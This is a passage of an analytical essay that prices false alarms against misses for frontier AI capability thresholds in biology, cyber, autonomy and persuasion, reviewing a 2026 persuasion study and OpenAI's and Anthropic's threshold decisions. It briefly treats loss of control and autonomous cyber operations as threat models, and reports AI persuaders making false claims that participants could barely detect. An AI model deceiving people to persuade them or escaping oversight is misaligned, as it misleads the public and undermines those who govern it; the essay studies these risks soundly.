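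Suppose such a delay costs $10 billion (an invented figure) whether or not the threshold has been crossed. The table shows how harmful a miss would have to be to justify the delay. The last column expresses that harm as an equivalent reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills five million people.

| Probability that AI has doubled the pace of research | How many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be | Harm the delay must prevent | Equivalent cut in the chance of catastrophe |
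|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.1 | $31 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10% | 9 | $100 billion | 1 in 440 |
| 1% | 99 | $1,000 billion | 1 in 44 |

The 32% in the top row comes from Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz, refitted its November estimate 100 times and got 2 or more in 32 of the refits. The refits account for noise in the benchmark scores but not for doubt about what the scores measure, so the true uncertainty is larger. If METR's interval is treated as roughly log-normal, the chance of a doubling is 37% with the curve centred on 1.9 and 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval.

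A developer then has to judge whether a six-week delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,400. It might, because research may be moving at twice its former pace, so six weeks now bring about as much progress as 11 weeks did before, and safety staff can use the time. But METR considered the current risk low, and a delay helps only to the extent that the company finishes safeguards it would otherwise have lacked.

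Rivals may also catch up during a delay. Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of it. If the lead reduces the danger, losing part of it raises the cost of a false alarm and lowers the cost of a miss. The company's private losses also raise the cost of a false alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position loses far more from an unnecessary delay than the public does.

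### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers can test persuasion directly on willing people, which they can't do with an epidemic. In June 2026 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants then rated the position again.

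The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. Fifty-six had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, and four of those were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median professional canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

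| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching improved their performance by one point, which was not statistically significant. No individual debater or online worker had an estimate above the AI's average.

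The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

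In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a median of 14 minutes, which few campaigns can expect from their audiences.

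### Why persuasion has no price

The developer doubts whether the model has the dangerous ability in biology, but there is little doubt that it can persuade people, at least in text. If the probability that it has an ability is 99%, restrictions are justified whenever a miss is more than 1/99 as bad as a false alarm. For persuasion, this assumes that restricting the model prevents more harm than it causes, which people disagree about.

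The harm from persuasion is diffuse. If a campaign's chatbot talks to ten million voters and moves each of them by two points on some issue, no voter suffers a measurable loss, and whether the country is worse off depends on whether the campaign was right. The donations are easier to count but raise the same problem. If the 14.7p difference held for ten million conversations, the AI would raise about £1.5 million more. That is a benefit if the money goes to a charity and a theft if it goes to a fraudster, so whether it counts towards a or b depends on the user.

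Hackenburg and colleagues add that any harm depends on what the AI displaces. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

The harm from restrictions is also hard to estimate, because many countries' laws protect political argument, including much that is misleading. A government that required companies to block persuasive political answers would suppress speech that it must allow from a canvasser. A company may restrict its own model, but it then decides which positions the model will argue for, so a safeguard against concentrated influence could increase it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that control the strongest models could tilt public contests in this way.

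Limits on length and speed don't favor any side, and in the experiment they reduced the AI's effect by about 30%. They would also slow down everyone who wanted a long answer about something else, unless the developer could reliably detect attempts to persuade.

Developers and regulators differ on whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI removed it from its tracked categories in April 2025, choosing to handle it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its revised framework reserved tracking for risks that were, among other things, severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. The later finding that most of the persuasive effect fades within months fits that reasoning, though a short-lived shift could still decide a vote held the next day. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful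 manipulation in September 2025, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Chin notes that the EU's code for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation, while the list agreed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers only CBRN, advanced cyber and autonomous behaviour.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rates 18 models available by mid-2025. Most fall in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards, and none do for cyber offence. The lab set its persuasion cutoff at a significant shift in opinion, which measures ability, so the ratings can't show that persuasion was the greater danger.

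### The four domains side by side

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form and spread of harm** | A rare epidemic that could spread worldwide | Frequent attacks, with losses spread over many victims | Loss of control, or progress that outruns safeguards | Small shifts in opinion across many people, and fraud |
| **Cost of a miss (b), per year** | $9 billion to $2.2 trillion | $3 billion to $30 billion | Described in words | Unpriced; possibly below zero |
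| **Cost of a false alarm (a), per year** | About $1 billion for filters | About $1 billion, plus delayed fixes | Delay to new models; unpriced | Lost lawful speech and information; unpriced |
| **Quality of tests** | Few and small trials; weak on modest uplift | Many benchmarks; uncertain link to real attacks | Indirect; evidence partly secret | Large randomised experiments |
| **Cutoff (p*)** | 0.05% to 11% | 3% to 33% | None; break-even ratio of about 2 at a 32% probability | None; the ability is nearly certain |
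| **Input that matters most** | The chance and size of the worst epidemics | How much the model adds to existing damage | How much a delay reduces the chance of catastrophe | Whether restrictions do more good than harm |

The biology and cyber figures follow the formula only roughly, because they use the harm that safeguards would prevent as b and leave out the cost of the safeguards. This makes little difference at cutoffs of a few per cent. The cyber range also assumes that a model would add 1% to 10% to existing damage of $300 billion a year. The range would be higher if the damage figure were lower.

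### The cost ratios behind the 2026 decisions

The break-even ratio, (1 − p)/p, also shows what a past decision implied about the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm. If restricting the model was right, a miss costs at least that many times as much as a false alarm, and if clearing it was right, at most that many times as much. The table applies this to OpenAI's and Anthropic's main decisions of the year. Neither company announced a cost ratio, and only Anthropic's research decision came with anything like a probability, so the other probabilities are assumptions.

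| Decision | Probability of danger | How bad a miss must be, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, as a precaution (February) | Assumed 10% | At least 9 times |
| OpenAI adds safeguards for Astra because it can't rule out Critical cyber capability (August) | Assumed 10% | At least 9 times |
| OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical (September) | Above 50% | As bad is enough |
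| Anthropic keeps Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 below its second biology threshold (September and November) | Assumed 1% | At most 99 times |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 below its research threshold (9 November) | 32% | At most 2.1 times |
| Anthropic declares the research threshold met because of future models (10 November) | Above 50% | As bad is enough |

OpenAI's cyber decisions look reasonable under most of the estimates. If GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, has a 10% chance of High capability, the precaution pays off if that capability would add at least $10 billion a year to cyber damage and safeguards costing $1 billion would prevent it. That $10 billion is about 3% of $300 billion. OpenAI had even more reason to act early on Astra, because it expected further test results within weeks and could have loosened the controls if they were reassuring.

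Anthropic calls its biology threshold for novel weapons CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but if the new standard is harder to meet, some models that met the old one will fall short of it, even though neither the evidence nor the costs of error have changed.

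The evidence is mixed. Anthropic had teams use the model on stand-in research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. As Mowshowitz recounts, graders estimated that teams would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. If the true probability were 1%, clearing the model would be a close call under Righetti's median estimates, under which a miss is roughly 100 times as bad as a $1 billion false alarm. At 5%, clearing it would be clearly wrong. Those estimates are for known viruses, and a novel one could be worse. But Anthropic already has biology filters, so the benefit of a higher classification would be only the harm that further measures prevent.

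Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 below its second cyber threshold, which covers models that can run whole operations on their own, develop new means of attack and persist as defenders adapt. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. It nearly reached the maximum score on one test of writing attacks, so that test will be of little use for judging later models. OpenAI put Astra at its highest cyber level, which it defines in broadly similar terms. Without probabilities from both companies, nobody can tell whether they saw different abilities in their models or required different amounts of evidence.

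The research decision is the hardest to justify by comparing the harm from each kind of error. At a 32% probability that AI progress had doubled, clearing Mythos 5.2 makes sense only if missing a doubling is at most about twice as bad as wrongly announcing one. A wrong announcement seems much less harmful than a missed doubling, since Anthropic has not committed to the strictest measures in its policy. More likely, the company treated the question as one of fact and answered "no" because a doubling was less likely than not, which amounts to a cutoff of 50%.

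Anthropic can also argue that the threshold covers only the speed-up that AI causes. METR attributes most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 70% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace 1.63-fold. Mowshowitz rejects the company's reading, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic called its assessment "uncertain" on 9 November, and a day later it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Someone who read only the 9 November document would still have misjudged how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

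### Differences that survive the uncertainty

Biology should usually have a lower cutoff than cyber when their safeguards cost about the same. The cutoffs would match only if a model added as much harm through hacking as Righetti expects from epidemics. With his median estimates, that harm is $105 billion a year, or about 35% of existing cyber damage. With the approximate means, it is $440 billion, so the model would have to more than double cyber damage. The order could reverse if the expected harm from epidemics is lower. At the low end of his range, biology adds only $9 billion, which a model could match by raising cyber damage by 3%. Valuing each death at $3 million instead of $8.75 million reduces the median figure to $36 billion, or 12% of cyber damage.

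The choice of safeguard can affect the cutoff more than the domain does. Withholding a biology model at a cost of $20 billion a year gave a cutoff of 19%, well inside the range for cyber filters.

Autonomy can't be reliably ranked against the other domains, because its cutoff could be 0.2%, close to biology's, or 23%, close to cyber's, depending on what "very unlikely" means. The decision about AI research is less uncertain than the cutoff. When the probability of danger is a third or more, a precaution is worth taking for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and few people who worry about loss of control would put the ratio lower.

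More tests would also help some of these decisions much more than others. Another experiment on whether AI can out-argue debaters would hardly change a decision about persuasion, because the answer is no longer in much doubt and the dispute is about the value of the speech. A larger laboratory trial could change whether a biology model is judged above or below its cutoff. For AI research, the evidence already exists, but Anthropic has redacted most of what METR considered informative. Publishing more of it might settle more than a new test would.
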